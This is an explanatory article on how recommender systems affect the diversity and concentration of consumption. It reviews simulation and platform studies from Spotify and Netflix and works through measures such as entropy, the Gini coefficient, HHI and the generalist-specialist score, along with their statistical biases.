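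The main measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are consumed equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all consumption. At the end of the two years, Last.fm listeners who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly over the artists they played, with all eight recommenders. On Amazon the differences were small, and with some recommenders individual users' purchases were spread slightly less evenly at middle adoption rates.

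Consumption across the Amazon catalogue, by contrast, generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. A recommender called SpectralCF had the largest effect, raising the collective Gini from 0.71 at an adoption rate of 0 to 0.95 at a rate of 1. Coffee purchases were 36 percent higher at a rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86 percent lower. SpectralCF and two other recommenders, BPR and DCN-V2, also more than doubled the average overlap between shoppers' purchases. On Last.fm, the overlap never rose by more than about 15 percent.

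The 0.71 and 0.95 figures come from the ends of separate simulations, so they do not describe a rise over 24 months. Much of the gap may also have little to do with feedback. In tests before the simulation began, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7 percent of the Amazon items, or about 25. DCN-V2 and BPR covered 4.1 and 7.5 percent, and the other five recommenders covered between 39 and 71 percent. If people always choose from a few dozen items, purchases will become concentrated even if the company never retrains the model. Barlacchi and colleagues did not run a simulation without retraining, which would have separated the effect of this initial narrowness from that of retraining.

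### Whether the recommender causes the fall in individual diversity

When Barlacchi and colleagues followed each simulation month by month, the result for individuals seemed to reverse. At every adoption rate, the average individual Gini rose steadily, meaning people's consumption became less even. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

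But individual diversity fell along a similar path even at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody ever takes a recommendation, so the recommender cannot have caused that fall. The simulated people have a feedback loop of their own, because they draw many of their independent choices from their past purchases and from already popular items.

The way the researchers count consumption probably contributes as well. Their program adds each month's choices to the existing history, and they appear to calculate the Gini over that whole history. In an earlier version of the work, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) state that their final data combine the training records with all 24 simulated months. A cumulative measure like this can rise even if nobody's habits change.

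Suppose a shopper buys coffee and one new product every month. Each month's purchases are equally varied, with a Gini of 0. After a year, the shopper has bought coffee 12 times and 12 other products once each, so the cumulative Gini is 0.42. After two years it is 0.46. The shopper has tried new things at a constant rate, but the cumulative Gini shows a steep loss of diversity that then levels off.

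The Gini coefficient also excludes everything the person has not consumed, so someone who buys only coffee scores 0, the same as someone who buys 200 products once each. It measures how evenly a person's consumption is spread across the things they already consume, and their range could shrink without raising it.

Comparing the same month at different adoption rates gives an estimate of the recommender's contribution. At higher rates, the Gini starts lower and then rises similarly. In most of the final comparisons, people who followed recommendations still had more even histories than people who ignored them. These results therefore give little reason to attribute the fall over time to the recommender, and most suggest that it made individual consumption more even. It may still have contributed slightly to the fall, since the study does not report how the slopes differ. Calculating the Gini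 separately for each month's choices and comparing it with the result at zero adoption would give a clearer answer.

The evidence on catalogue concentration is stronger. On Amazon, concentration initially rose faster at higher adoption rates, so the recommender had an effect. The rise then slowed in both datasets, and Barlacchi and colleagues infer that the system was approaching saturation. Some of that slowing may again be an arithmetic effect, because each new month is a smaller share of a growing history.

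### Drift when tastes stay fixed

In *Algorithmic Drift*, Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024) include a comparison without a recommender. They simulate 2,000 users and label half the items "harmful" and half "neutral". Harmful items make up at most 20 percent of non-radicalised users' starting histories, at least 80 percent of radicalised users', and a share in between for semi-radicalised users.

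Two settings control how users respond to recommendations. Resistance is the probability that a user ignores them and chooses from the whole catalogue. Inertia is the probability that a user who chooses from the recommended items follows the recommender's scores instead of personal taste. Each user makes 100 choices in a row, and the simulation repeats this 50 times from the same starting point to map the paths the user might take.

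Coppolillo and colleagues then calculate two measures. Delta Target Consumption is the change in the harmful share of a user's history. If 2 of someone's first 20 items were harmful, and 24 of 120 are harmful after they consume 100 more, the share has risen by 10 percentage points, from 10 to 20 percent. The Algorithmic Drift Score runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the user's paths tend to lead into harmful items and stay there, or lead out of them.

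Drift was strongest when users had low resistance and high inertia. It also depended on the mix of users. When 90 percent of users were semi-radicalised, both measures showed clear drift, but when the three groups were equal in size, the results were close to those without a recommender. Semi-radicalised users share items with both extremes, so collaborative filtering can link the two extremes through them. Drift could therefore differ between two services that run the same algorithm.

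The two measures can also give different results. When the researchers made more choices random, non-radicalised users consumed slightly more harmful items because they had started with so few. The drift score hardly changed, since these random choices did not lead users to consume more harmful items later.

In the simulation, users' consumption changes while their underlying tastes stay fixed, although the study describes its subject as preference change. The model receives each user's updated history but does not retrain. The simulation therefore shows that recommendations alone can make consumption drift. A later version of *Algorithmic Drift* adds tests on real-world datasets.

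Consumption can also change because people leave. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal et al., 2026) models a majority of users who like popular items and a minority who like niche ones. The better their recommendations, the more often users visit. The recommender learns from whoever visits, so if niche users visit less, it has less data about them and serves them worse. Overall consumption shifts towards popular items, although no individual's taste has changed.

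Shashidhar and colleagues prove that, when the two groups are hard enough to tell apart, the system moves towards losing the niche users if the majority's share exceeds a threshold. This threshold moves as visiting rates change. In one example, the majority makes up 50 percent of users and the threshold starts at 53.2 percent, so at first both groups visit more often, and an operator checking retention would see no problem. The threshold then falls to 49 percent, the trend reverses and the niche users eventually leave.

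The study also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Close to half of the listeners who mainly played niche items went at least 30 days without using the service, compared with about a quarter of those who mainly played popular ones. This fits the theory, but niche listeners may also leave for other reasons, such as gaps in the catalogue.

### What simulations can and cannot establish

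A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect, and unlike a company, it can repeat the same two years with and without a recommender. But its results may depend on details that look minor. In *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), Winecoff, Sun and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2018 simulation by Chaney and colleagues, which had found that recommenders make similar users behave more alike than an ideal recommender would. Chaney and colleagues had paired users by the recommender's current estimate of their tastes. Winecoff and colleagues first paired them by their true tastes, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code, and two of the algorithms then made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

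The two versions of Barlacchi and colleagues' paper differ in a similar way. In the 2025 version, moving from no adoption to full adoption lowered the individual Gini on Amazon by 11 to 35 percent, but in the 2026 version the change was only mild. The two versions use different samples of shoppers and partly different recommenders. The 2025 version also lists several influences that its simulation leaves out, including price and brand loyalty.

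A simulation result is, in Princeton CITP's words, "a statement about a model and not a real platform", so measuring the size of an effect on a real platform requires data from one. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test. The improvements increased total viewing and made it less concentrated, shifting it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little change for the most obscure.

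Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, attribute this to how much data is available on each title. A recommender with too little data on a title falls back on popular ones, and a better model needs less data to identify a title's audience. Moderately popular titles benefit most because they have enough viewers for the model to learn from, while obscure ones still have too few. Better models can therefore weaken popularity reinforcement.

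The experiment compares a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it does not measure how concentrated viewing would be without a recommender. It is also short compared with the simulations. If both versions learned from the same pool of viewing data, any reinforcement that worked through that pool would have affected both groups and would not appear in the difference between them.

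## Measuring how varied one person's consumption is

The diversity of a person's consumption depends on how many kinds of things they consume, how evenly they divide their time among those kinds and how different the kinds are. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) calls these variety, balance and disparity. The most common measures cover only variety and balance, so they can give the same score to someone who plays ten songs in ten styles and someone who plays ten songs in one style.

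### Entropy and the effective number of topics

Suppose that in one week a listener plays a rock song seven times, a blues song twice and a Gregorian chant once. If each genre counts as a topic, the three topics have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. To calculate Shannon entropy, which the Spotify podcast experiment also used, multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

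H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

With three topics, entropy reaches its maximum of 1.10 when each has a third of the plays.

An entropy of 0.80 is hard to interpret by itself. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that entropy measures uncertainty, and that ecologists had been wrong to treat it as diversity itself. With logarithms to base 2, a habitat with eight equally common species has an entropy of 3 and one with sixteen has an entropy of 4, although most people would call the second twice as diverse. Jost converts entropy into an effective number, which is the number of equally common species, or topics, that would give the same entropy. With natural logarithms, the effective number is e^H, where H is the entropy. For the listener, this is e^0.80, or 2.23, so the week was about as varied as one divided equally between slightly more than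 two topics. If the effective number falls from 4 to 2, variety has halved. The 11.51 percent fall in entropy in the podcast experiment does not directly show how much variety fell.

Other effective numbers give more or less weight to rare topics. The simplest is the number of topics, which is 3 here. Another is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, or 1/(0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 1.85, which depends more on the dominant topic. If the listener replaces the chant with a third play of the blues song, the count falls by 33 percent, the entropy-based number by 17 percent and the number based on squares by 7 percent. A monitor that uses the count will react whenever someone tries a topic and drops it, while one that uses squares will react mainly when a favourite topic comes to dominate. Jost prefers the entropy-based number because it weights each topic exactly by its share.

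Effective numbers can also separate regular habits from occasional visits. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares users of Reddit with those of Moltbook, a similar site for AI agents. It calculates each user's effective number of communities and keeps only that many, choosing the ones where the user is most active.

### Distance between items

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) compares a person who plays two Beatles songs equally often with one who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant equally often. Both people have an entropy of 0.69 and an effective number of 2, because these measures depend only on each song's share of plays (0.5 and 0.5), not on how similar the songs are.

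Grouping songs by genre solves part of the problem. The two Beatles songs would probably share a genre, which would lower their effective number to 1. But funk and chant would then score the same as funk and soul. Ecologists have the same difficulty with species. Leinster and Cobbold's *Measuring diversity* notes that, by the usual indices, six species of barnacle are no less diverse than six dramatically different species.

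One way to include these differences is to give every pair of items a distance and take the average, which recommender researchers call intra-list distance. In the example, the distance might be 0 between two plays of the same song, 0.2 between rock and blues, and 1 between the chant and either of the others. Ten plays make 45 pairs, of which 14 pair rock with blues, 9 include the chant and 22 pair a song with itself. The average distance is therefore (14 × 0.2 + 9 × 1)/45 = 0.26. If the blues song were as far from rock as the chant is, the average would rise to 0.51, but the entropy would still be 0.80.

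But the average distance between items can rise when consumption becomes more repetitive. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, show that this measure gives high scores to items from two distant groups, even if the items within each group are nearly identical. For example, if four songs are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, their average distance is 0.56. If two are at each end, it is 0.67, although the listener now has only two kinds of song. When they selected items from film and product data to get the largest average distance, the results often included near-duplicates.

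Another measure, called dispersion, is the smallest distance between any two items. It is 0.33 for the evenly spaced songs and 0 for the two pairs. Dispersion can work well for choosing a varied list of recommendations, but it is a poor measure of how varied someone's listening is, because it falls to 0 when they play any song twice.

Leinster and Cobbold combine similarity with effective numbers. Their method gives each pair of items a similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). In its simplest form, it divides 1 by the average similarity of two plays drawn at random, where the same play can be drawn twice. If the two Beatles songs have a similarity of 0.9, the result is 1/0.95 = 1.05, so they count as barely more than one song. If the funk song and the chant have a similarity of 0.1, the result is 1/0.55 = 1.82. The rock, blues and chant listener scores 1.31, compared with 1.85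 if the three songs had nothing in common. This version still averages over pairs, so it has the same weakness with two distant groups.

### The generalist-specialist score

Spotify has more than 50 million songs, too many for anyone to set the distance between every pair by hand. In *Generalists and Specialists*, Waller and Anderson (2019) developed a measure that derives these distances from users' behaviour. They used it for Reddit communities and GitHub projects, and Anderson and colleagues later applied it to songs. The calculation has four steps.

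1. Give every song a vector, a list of numbers that serves as its coordinates. Spotify uses word2vec, an algorithm that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. It treats playlists as documents and songs as words, so songs that often share a playlist end up close together.
2. Average the vectors of everything the person played, counting each song once for every play. The result is the person's centre.
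3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each song and the centre. This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
4. Average these similarities, again counting each song once for every play.

Real song vectors at Spotify have 40 numbers, but three are enough for the example.

| Song | Plays | Vector | Similarity to the centre |
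|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 7 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.98 |
| Blues | 2 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.87 |
| Chant | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.11 |

The centre is 0.7 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.86, 0.12, 0.10). The generalist-specialist score, or GS-score, is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.87.

A high score means narrow consumption, and a person who plays only one song scores 1. The direction is easy to get wrong because Waller and Anderson define the score so that specialists rank highest, but they reverse this in a sentence of their introduction. *Investigating the Relationship Between User Specialization and Toxicity on Reddit* (2024) repeats the reversed version. An engineer who relied on it to detect narrowing would set an alert that went off when listening became broader.

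If all vectors have length 1, the square of the GS-score equals the average similarity between two randomly drawn plays. In the example, a score of 0.87 means an average similarity of 0.76. With the similarities assumed earlier, the two Beatles songs together score 0.97, and the funk song and the chant together score 0.74. Because the score reflects average similarity, someone who alternates between two distant styles can look like a broad listener.

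One Reddit user with a score of 0.96 had written only in three communities about weddings and engagements. Another, with a score of 0.63, had written in communities about a video game, Australia and horror, among others. Waller and Anderson checked the score against human judgement with an online quiz, in which 144 people compared 1,807 pairs of Reddit users and chose the greater specialist in each. People agreed with the score more often when the two users' scores were further apart (correlation 0.94). Each user in the quiz had exactly four communities, so the quiz did not test whether the score works equally well for people with very different amounts of activity.

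### Listening on Spotify

Anderson and colleagues calculated GS-scores for more than 100 million paying Spotify users, who played songs about 70 billion times in the first 28 days of July 2019. Among active listeners, the scores centred on about 0.5, but there were extreme specialists and extreme generalists at every level of activity. On the same data, the GS-score and the entropy of a user's genres had a correlation of −0.77, so the two measures usually agree but could still lead to different conclusions about many individuals.

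The study divides listening into organic and programmed. Organic listening is what users choose themselves, through search, their own collections or playlists made by other users. Programmed listening comes from personalised playlists, algorithmic radio stations and playlists compiled by Spotify's editors. Anderson and colleagues scored how varied each kind was for each user, and for the vast majority programmed listening was narrower. The gap was smaller among older users, whose organic listening was narrower and programmed listening broader than younger users'.

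This does not show that the recommender narrows what people hear. People may turn to a radio station when they want more of the same, and search when they want something new. A station that starts from one song is also narrow by design.

Users with broader listening were more likely to stay. Anderson and colleagues checked whether tens of millions of subscribers active in July 2018 were still active a year later. They also checked how many users of the free version had become subscribers. In both cases, they compared people who had played similar numbers of songs. The table gives the difference from the overall average, in percentage points.

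| Group | Outcome after a year | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers | Had left | +30 | +5 |
| Highly active subscribers | Had left | +3 | −7 |
| Most active free users | Had subscribed | +3 | +38 |

Among highly active subscribers, retention varied more with the GS-score than with further differences in activity, although activity is traditionally the best predictor of whether a user will stay.

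The study does not show that the association is causal, and Anderson and colleagues state in slides for a talk on it that "our analyses are correlational". Keen music fans may explore widely and also keep their subscriptions, in which case making a casual listener's music more varied would not make that person stay. Free users also have limited control over which songs they hear, so their scores partly reflect the restrictions of the free version. An operator can use a rising GS-score to help predict who will leave without knowing the cause, but before changing the ranking, the operator needs evidence that the change would help.

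The score was fairly stable. The correlation between users' scores in July 2018 and the following month was 0.72, and after a year it was 0.56. Anderson and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that a month of listening is a somewhat noisy sample of a person's habits. If noise were the only reason the 0.72 fell short of 1, and were equally strong every month, the correlation between people's underlying habits a year apart would be about 0.56/0.72, or 0.78. Some people did change, but most kept roughly their place relative to others. The correlation would have been the same if every user's score had risen by 0.1, so it cannot show whether everyone moved together.

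People whose listening became broader over the year shifted from programmed to organic listening, especially to their own playlists. Part of this may be arithmetic. If someone's organic listening is broader than their programmed listening, shifting toward organic listening will usually lower their overall score, even if neither kind has changed.

Anderson and colleagues also ran a one-week randomised experiment with 540,000 free users, varying the order of songs in seven playlists, each devoted to a decade of music. Ranking songs by closeness to the user's centre instead of by popularity raised the number of songs played by 25.66 percent among specialists and 10.03 percent among generalists. The experiment therefore shows that specialists respond more strongly to recommendations similar to their usual listening. It measured plays and skips, and did not test whether those recommendations narrowed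 anyone's listening.

### When the score changes but the listening does not

All these measures depend on choices about the data, and a change in those choices can look like a change in behaviour. Labels are the most obvious case, since finer labels raise measured variety. Jost describes a "doubling" property, by which a listener's effective number rises from 4 to 8 if every category is split into two equal halves. Coarse labels can hide a real change, since someone can move from all kinds of sport to boxing alone while the "sport" share stays the same. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* points out that a variety of news categories is not a variety of viewpoints. When labels change, the operator has to apply the new ones to the reference period too, or keep calculating the measures with the old labels until a new reference period is available.

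The GS-score doesn't need labels, but it depends on the vectors. Spotify retrains its vectors every day to include new songs. If a new version lowered the similarity between the rock and blues songs in the example from 0.8 to 0.6, the listener's score would fall from 0.87 to 0.84, although the ten plays were the same. Waller and Anderson also found that small changes to the training settings could make the vectors much less accurate. When they tested the vectors with analogies, such as matching a city with its basketball team, better settings raised the share of exact answers from 30 to 72 percent.

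Retraining could also hide or exaggerate the recommender's effect. If Spotify often recommends two songs together and users put both in their playlists, the next version of the vectors will place the songs closer together. People who play both will then seem narrower than before. Anderson and colleagues avoided day-to-day shifts by using the vectors from a single day, 28 July 2019. Fixed vectors eventually become a problem for a long-running monitor, because they don't cover songs released later. The operator can then switch to a new version, provided it recalculates the scores for the reference period with the new vectors. It therefore has to keep records of what people played, not just their scores.

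The length of the period also affects the result. Someone who listens only to rock one week, only jazz the next, then only folk, then only soul has an effective number of 1 for each week and up to 4 for the month. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a recommender could lower the weekly figures without changing the monthly one. Anderson and colleagues always used 28-day periods, so that each contained four of every weekday.

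The rule for what counts as a play can have a similar effect. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), a study of the streaming service Deezer, includes only plays longer than 30 seconds and leaves out tracks a user heard only once in the year. These rules suit a study of how people become familiar with music, but they would remove much of the exploration that a diversity monitor is meant to record. In the ten-play example, leaving out the single chant lowers the effective number from 2.23 to 1.70.

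### Why heavier use can look like more variety

The most troublesome error comes from having too few observations. The usual way to calculate entropy, called the plug-in estimate, puts the observed shares straight into the formula, and the result is too low on average. Someone whose taste is spread equally over ten topics will, in 20 plays, miss one topic on average and play some of the others four or five times. The sample is therefore less even than the person's taste, so its entropy is lower.

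With K topics and n plays, the plug-in estimate is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n), a standard approximation given in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022). For 10 topics and 20 plays, this is 9/40, or 0.225. The table shows the effect on the estimate for the listener with ten equal topics, whose true entropy is 2.30.

| Plays | Entropy too low by about | Apparent effective number |
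|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.225 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 0.090 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 9.6 |
| 500 | 0.009 | 9.9 |

If this person goes from 20 plays a month to 100, their apparent variety rises by about a fifth even if their taste doesn't change. A recommender that only persuaded people to listen more would therefore seem to have broadened their listening, and someone using the service less and less before giving it up would seem to be narrowing theirs. The formula also assumes that each play is a separate choice. When people play whole albums, 20 plays may represent only two or three choices, and the error is larger.

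The GS-score has a related bias, which makes listeners with few plays look more specialised than they are. Its square is the average similarity over all pairs of plays, including each play paired with itself. These self-pairs always have a similarity of 1, and they make up a larger part of the average when there are few plays. Suppose a listener's different plays have an average similarity of 0.25, which gives a score of 0.50 in the long run. With five plays, the expected squared score is 1/5 + 4/5 × 0.25 = 0.40, so the score is about 0.63. If all vectors have length 1, leaving out the self-pairs corrects the bias. For n plays, the average similarity between different plays is (n × GS² − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0.25 in this example. The bias may also have widened the gap between organic and programmed listening on Spotify, since anyone with fewer programmed than organic plays would seem narrower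 in their programmed listening for this reason alone.

Studies of other services find that more active users look more varied. In *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (2026), editors who had worked on more articles generally had higher diversity scores, though scores still differed widely among equally active editors. *Quantifying the diversity in users activity* found that how much users of music services listened affected their diversity scores, but only up to a threshold. Small-sample bias would produce this levelling off. But very active people may also really have wider interests, and comparing raw scores cannot separate the two explanations.

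One remedy is to add the missing (K − 1)/(2n) back to the estimate, but this requires knowing how many topics a person would eventually play. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) explains that the usual substitute is the number of topics seen so far, which makes the correction too small if the sample has missed some. More complex estimators try to account for the missed topics. Arora and colleagues compared six estimators on language data and found that one by Chao and Shen worked best with very little data, while one by Nemenman and colleagues was better with more. When they used the Nemenman estimator to repeat a published study of how nouns and adjectives go together, the measured association shrank by about a quarter to a half. Text has many more distinct words than a music service has genres, so the best estimator for monitoring consumption may be different.

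A simpler remedy is to compare samples of equal size, as *When Exposure Is Not Attention* did with recommended and clicked articles. A monitor could draw 20 random plays per user from each period and average the scores over many draws. The scores are still biased, but by similar amounts, so most of the error cancels out when they are compared. The monitor should sample both periods the same way, since 20 consecutive plays are likely to be more alike than 20 scattered over a month.

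The method excludes anyone with too few plays. The news study required at least five clicks per reader, and only 284 of the 553 readers with suitable records had that many. A monitor with a similar rule could stop measuring people just as they began to use the service less.

Anderson and colleagues chose a third approach, the activity-adjusted rank. They grouped users by how many songs they had played in a month and recorded each user's percentile within the group. Someone who plays 20 songs in July and 100 in August is compared with light listeners in July and heavy listeners in August. The bias affects everyone in a group about equally, so it has little effect on the ranks.

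A percentile shows only where a user stands relative to others in the same month. If the recommender made everybody's listening narrower by the same amount, the ranks wouldn't change and a monitor would miss this drift. The operator can avoid this by ranking current users against people with the same activity in the reference period, using the same vectors for both. The average percentile will then stay near 50 if listening hasn't changed, and rise if it has become narrower at every level of activity.

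## Measuring concentration across the catalogue and differences between users

An operator can't tell from the variety in each person's consumption whether everyone is consuming the same things. To find out, the operator can pool all users' consumption and measure how unevenly it is spread across the catalogue, or compare what different users consume.

### Four measures of concentration

Suppose a small video service has ten titles and records 100 plays a month. The table lists each title's plays, from most to least popular, in an ordinary month and after two different changes.

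| Month | Plays of the ten titles | Coverage | Effective catalogue size | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 100% | 5.36 | 0.464 | 0.176 |
| Top title pulls ahead | 40, 14, 11, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 100% | 5.36 | 0.464 | 0.212 |
| Last title loses its only play | 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 3, 0 | 90% | 5.34 | 0.466 | 0.177 |

Coverage here is the share of catalogue items played at least once. *A Comprehensive Survey of Evaluation Techniques for Recommendation Systems* (2023) defines it by recommendations instead of plays, as the number of different items recommended over a period divided by the number in the catalogue. Both versions measure only whether each item was played or recommended at all, so one play counts as much as a million. They also ignore how different the items are from each other. *DPE-Rec* (2026) describes a system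 that recommended fewer of the catalogue's items than a competing system but spread its recommendations more broadly across groups of similar items.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the titles' squared shares of plays. In the ordinary month it is 0.30² + 0.20² + … + 0.01² = 0.176, which is also the chance that two plays drawn at random, with the same play allowed twice, are of the same title. The HHI responds mainly to the most popular titles. The top title contributes 0.09, about half the total, while a title with a 1% share contributes 0.0001. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of titles based on squares, which falls from 5.7 to 4.7 when the top title pulls ahead.

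The Gini coefficient is based on a running total of the items' shares of consumption, plotted from the least popular item to the most popular. If all items are equally popular, the plot is a straight diagonal line. Otherwise it curves below the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is the area between the two as a fraction of the area under the diagonal.

Netflix uses a related measure, the effective catalogue size. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, explain that it is close to 1 if most viewing comes from a single video, and close to the number of videos if all of them get the same amount. The calculation numbers the titles from the most popular down and finds the average rank of a play:

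Effective catalogue size = 2 × (average rank of a play) − 1

In the ordinary month the average rank is 3.18, so the effective size is 5.36. The effective size always equals the number of titles multiplied by (1 − Gini), so for a fixed catalogue the two measures contain the same information.

This relation also explains why the Gini coefficient in the table didn't change when the top title gained plays, even though the HHI rose by 20 percent. The Gini coefficient depends only on the average rank of a play, so a play that moves from second place to first has the same effect as one that moves from tenth to ninth. The titles in second to fifth place lost 13 plays. Ten went to the top title, which lowered the average rank, and three went to the bottom three titles, which raised it by the same amount.

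The measures also respond differently when the catalogue grows. If the service adds ten titles that nobody plays, the HHI and the effective catalogue size stay the same, but coverage halves and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.464 to 0.732. A monitor that uses the Gini coefficient therefore needs a fixed list of titles, or it will raise an alarm whenever the company buys a back catalogue.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that the effective catalogue size was about four times larger with personalisation, but this figure does not measure how far personalisation spread viewing across the catalogue. Both sizes were calculated from how viewing was spread over positions in a ranking. The unpersonalised size uses one ranking of videos by overall popularity, while the personalised size uses a separate ranking for each member, so position 1 is a different video for different people. A recommender that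 always ranked first the video a member went on to watch would get a personalised size of 1, even if its members watched thousands of different titles.

### What simpler recommenders would do at Netflix

A more recent study gives a better estimate. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) calculated how viewing would change if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. They used a model rather than switching real users to simpler systems. In the model, each user watches one title a day or nothing. The chance of choosing a title depends on how well it fits the user's viewing history, and a recommendation raises that chance by an amount that depends on the title's place on the home page. They fitted the model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from.

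The main difficulty is that Netflix recommends titles to people who might have watched them anyway. Netflix adds random variation to its recommendations in order to learn, and the researchers used this variation to separate the effect of a recommendation from the user's taste. They then checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw some kinds of title more often and others less often. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

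The table shows how replacing the current recommender with each alternative would change viewing. Matrix factorisation, the type of method Netflix used around 2015, infers tastes from patterns in past viewing. The last column is calculated from the HHI.

| Replacement | Engagement | Gini | HHI | Effective number of titles (1/HHI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% | +3% |
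| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% | −30% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% | −27% |

If Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone, the effective number of titles watched, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), would fall by 30 percent. But the Gini coefficient would barely change, falling by 0.1 percent, so an operator who monitored only the Gini would conclude that viewing was spread as evenly as before.

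Zielnicki and colleagues explain that popularity ranking concentrates viewing on a small group of about equally dominant titles, while matrix factorisation also makes viewing more unequal within that group. The size of the catalogue probably matters too. With 7,000 titles, moving 1 percent of all viewing from the 100th most popular title to the first would raise the Gini coefficient by only about 0.0003. Moving 1 percent from titles around rank 4,000 to titles around rank 3,000 would raise it by about 0.003, though few viewers would notice. A slight shift among obscure titles can therefore cancel out a large shift at the top.

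Changes in the Gini coefficient can also look small because it cannot exceed 1. Netflix doesn't publish its coefficient, but if it were 0.95, the effective catalogue size would be 350 titles. The 1.1 percent rise in the coefficient under matrix factorisation would then cut that size by 21 percent, to 277. An operator who converted the coefficient into an effective catalogue size would notice this change. The conversion would not help with popularity ranking, where the effective size would rise from 350 to 357.

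Total engagement falls in all three cases, so an operator watching it in this study would know that something had gone wrong. But the size of the fall would be a poor guide to how much viewing had changed. Popularity ranking reduces engagement three times as much as matrix factorisation does, although the two raise concentration by similar amounts. Random recommendations reduce engagement most but hardly affect concentration.

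The exact figures depend on some simplifications. The researchers did not tune the matrix factorisation, which is not a system Netflix ran. They also assumed that users would trust the simpler recommendations as much as the current ones, so the real losses in engagement would probably be larger. The measures cover the whole catalogue, and the researchers do not report whether each person's viewing would become more or less varied.

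In the model, targeting helps moderately popular titles most, which agrees with the Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues. They divided titles into "superstars", a middle group and a long tail, and compared how each group's share of plays changed. A monitor could easily track these shares too, and they show where viewing has gone, which neither the Gini coefficient nor the HHI does. The operator should assign titles to groups in the reference period and keep them there. Otherwise, a title that becomes a hit moves into the top group, and all its viewing is counted there.

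### Comparing users directly

All these measures use only pooled consumption, which can stay the same while what users consume becomes less alike. To detect this change, the operator has to compare users with one another.

A common way to compare two users is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If one user watched titles A, B and C and another watched B, C and D, they share two titles out of four, so the index is 0.5. Averaging the index over many pairs of users gives a figure for the whole service that rises as people's consumption becomes more alike.

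The index ignores how much of each item people consume, so two users who both watch cooking and football have a topic overlap of 1 even if one spends 90 percent of the time on cooking and the other 90 percent on football. It also tends to rise when people consume more. If two users each pick 10 titles at random from a catalogue of 100, they will share about one, for an index of about 0.05. If each picks 50, they will share about 25, for an index of about 0.33. A recommender that only increased viewing could therefore seem to make people more alike. Comparing samples of equal size corrects for this, as it does for individual diversity.

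*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* uses a measure that accounts for the amounts consumed. It places every item on a line, with similar genres close together, and calculates the average position of what each user consumed and the variance around that average. Between-user diversity is the variance of the users' averages, and within-user diversity is the average of their variances.

Suppose one user watches items at positions 2 and 4 and another watches items at 6 and 8. Each user's own variance is 1, and their averages, 3 and 7, have a variance of 4. The variance of all four items together is 5. When everyone consumes the same number of items, the total variance always equals the average variance within users plus the variance between their averages. A rise in the total could therefore mean that each person's range has widened or that people's averages have moved apart.

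The study applied these measures to 1,000 simulated users who each chose one item in each of 100 rounds. Compared with no recommendations, three recommenders based on past consumption greatly reduced the differences between users but hardly changed average within-user diversity. The average hardly changed because users with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range of genres, while users with niche tastes consumed a wider one. Both changes happened because the recommenders drew all users towards the most popular genres. A monitor should therefore report within-user diversity separately for mainstream and niche users.

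The method needs a meaningful order, which topics such as cooking, football and news don't have. Entropy provides a similar split for such topics.

### Splitting pooled entropy into two parts

Suppose all users are equally active. Let p be the share of one user's consumption that goes to a given topic, and let m be the average of p over all users. Because the users are equally active, m is also the topic's share of pooled consumption. The pooled entropy, summed over topics, is

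−Σ m ln m

Since m is the average of the users' values of p, this equals the average over users of −Σ p ln m. For each user, adding and subtracting Σ p ln p gives

−Σ p ln m = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/m)

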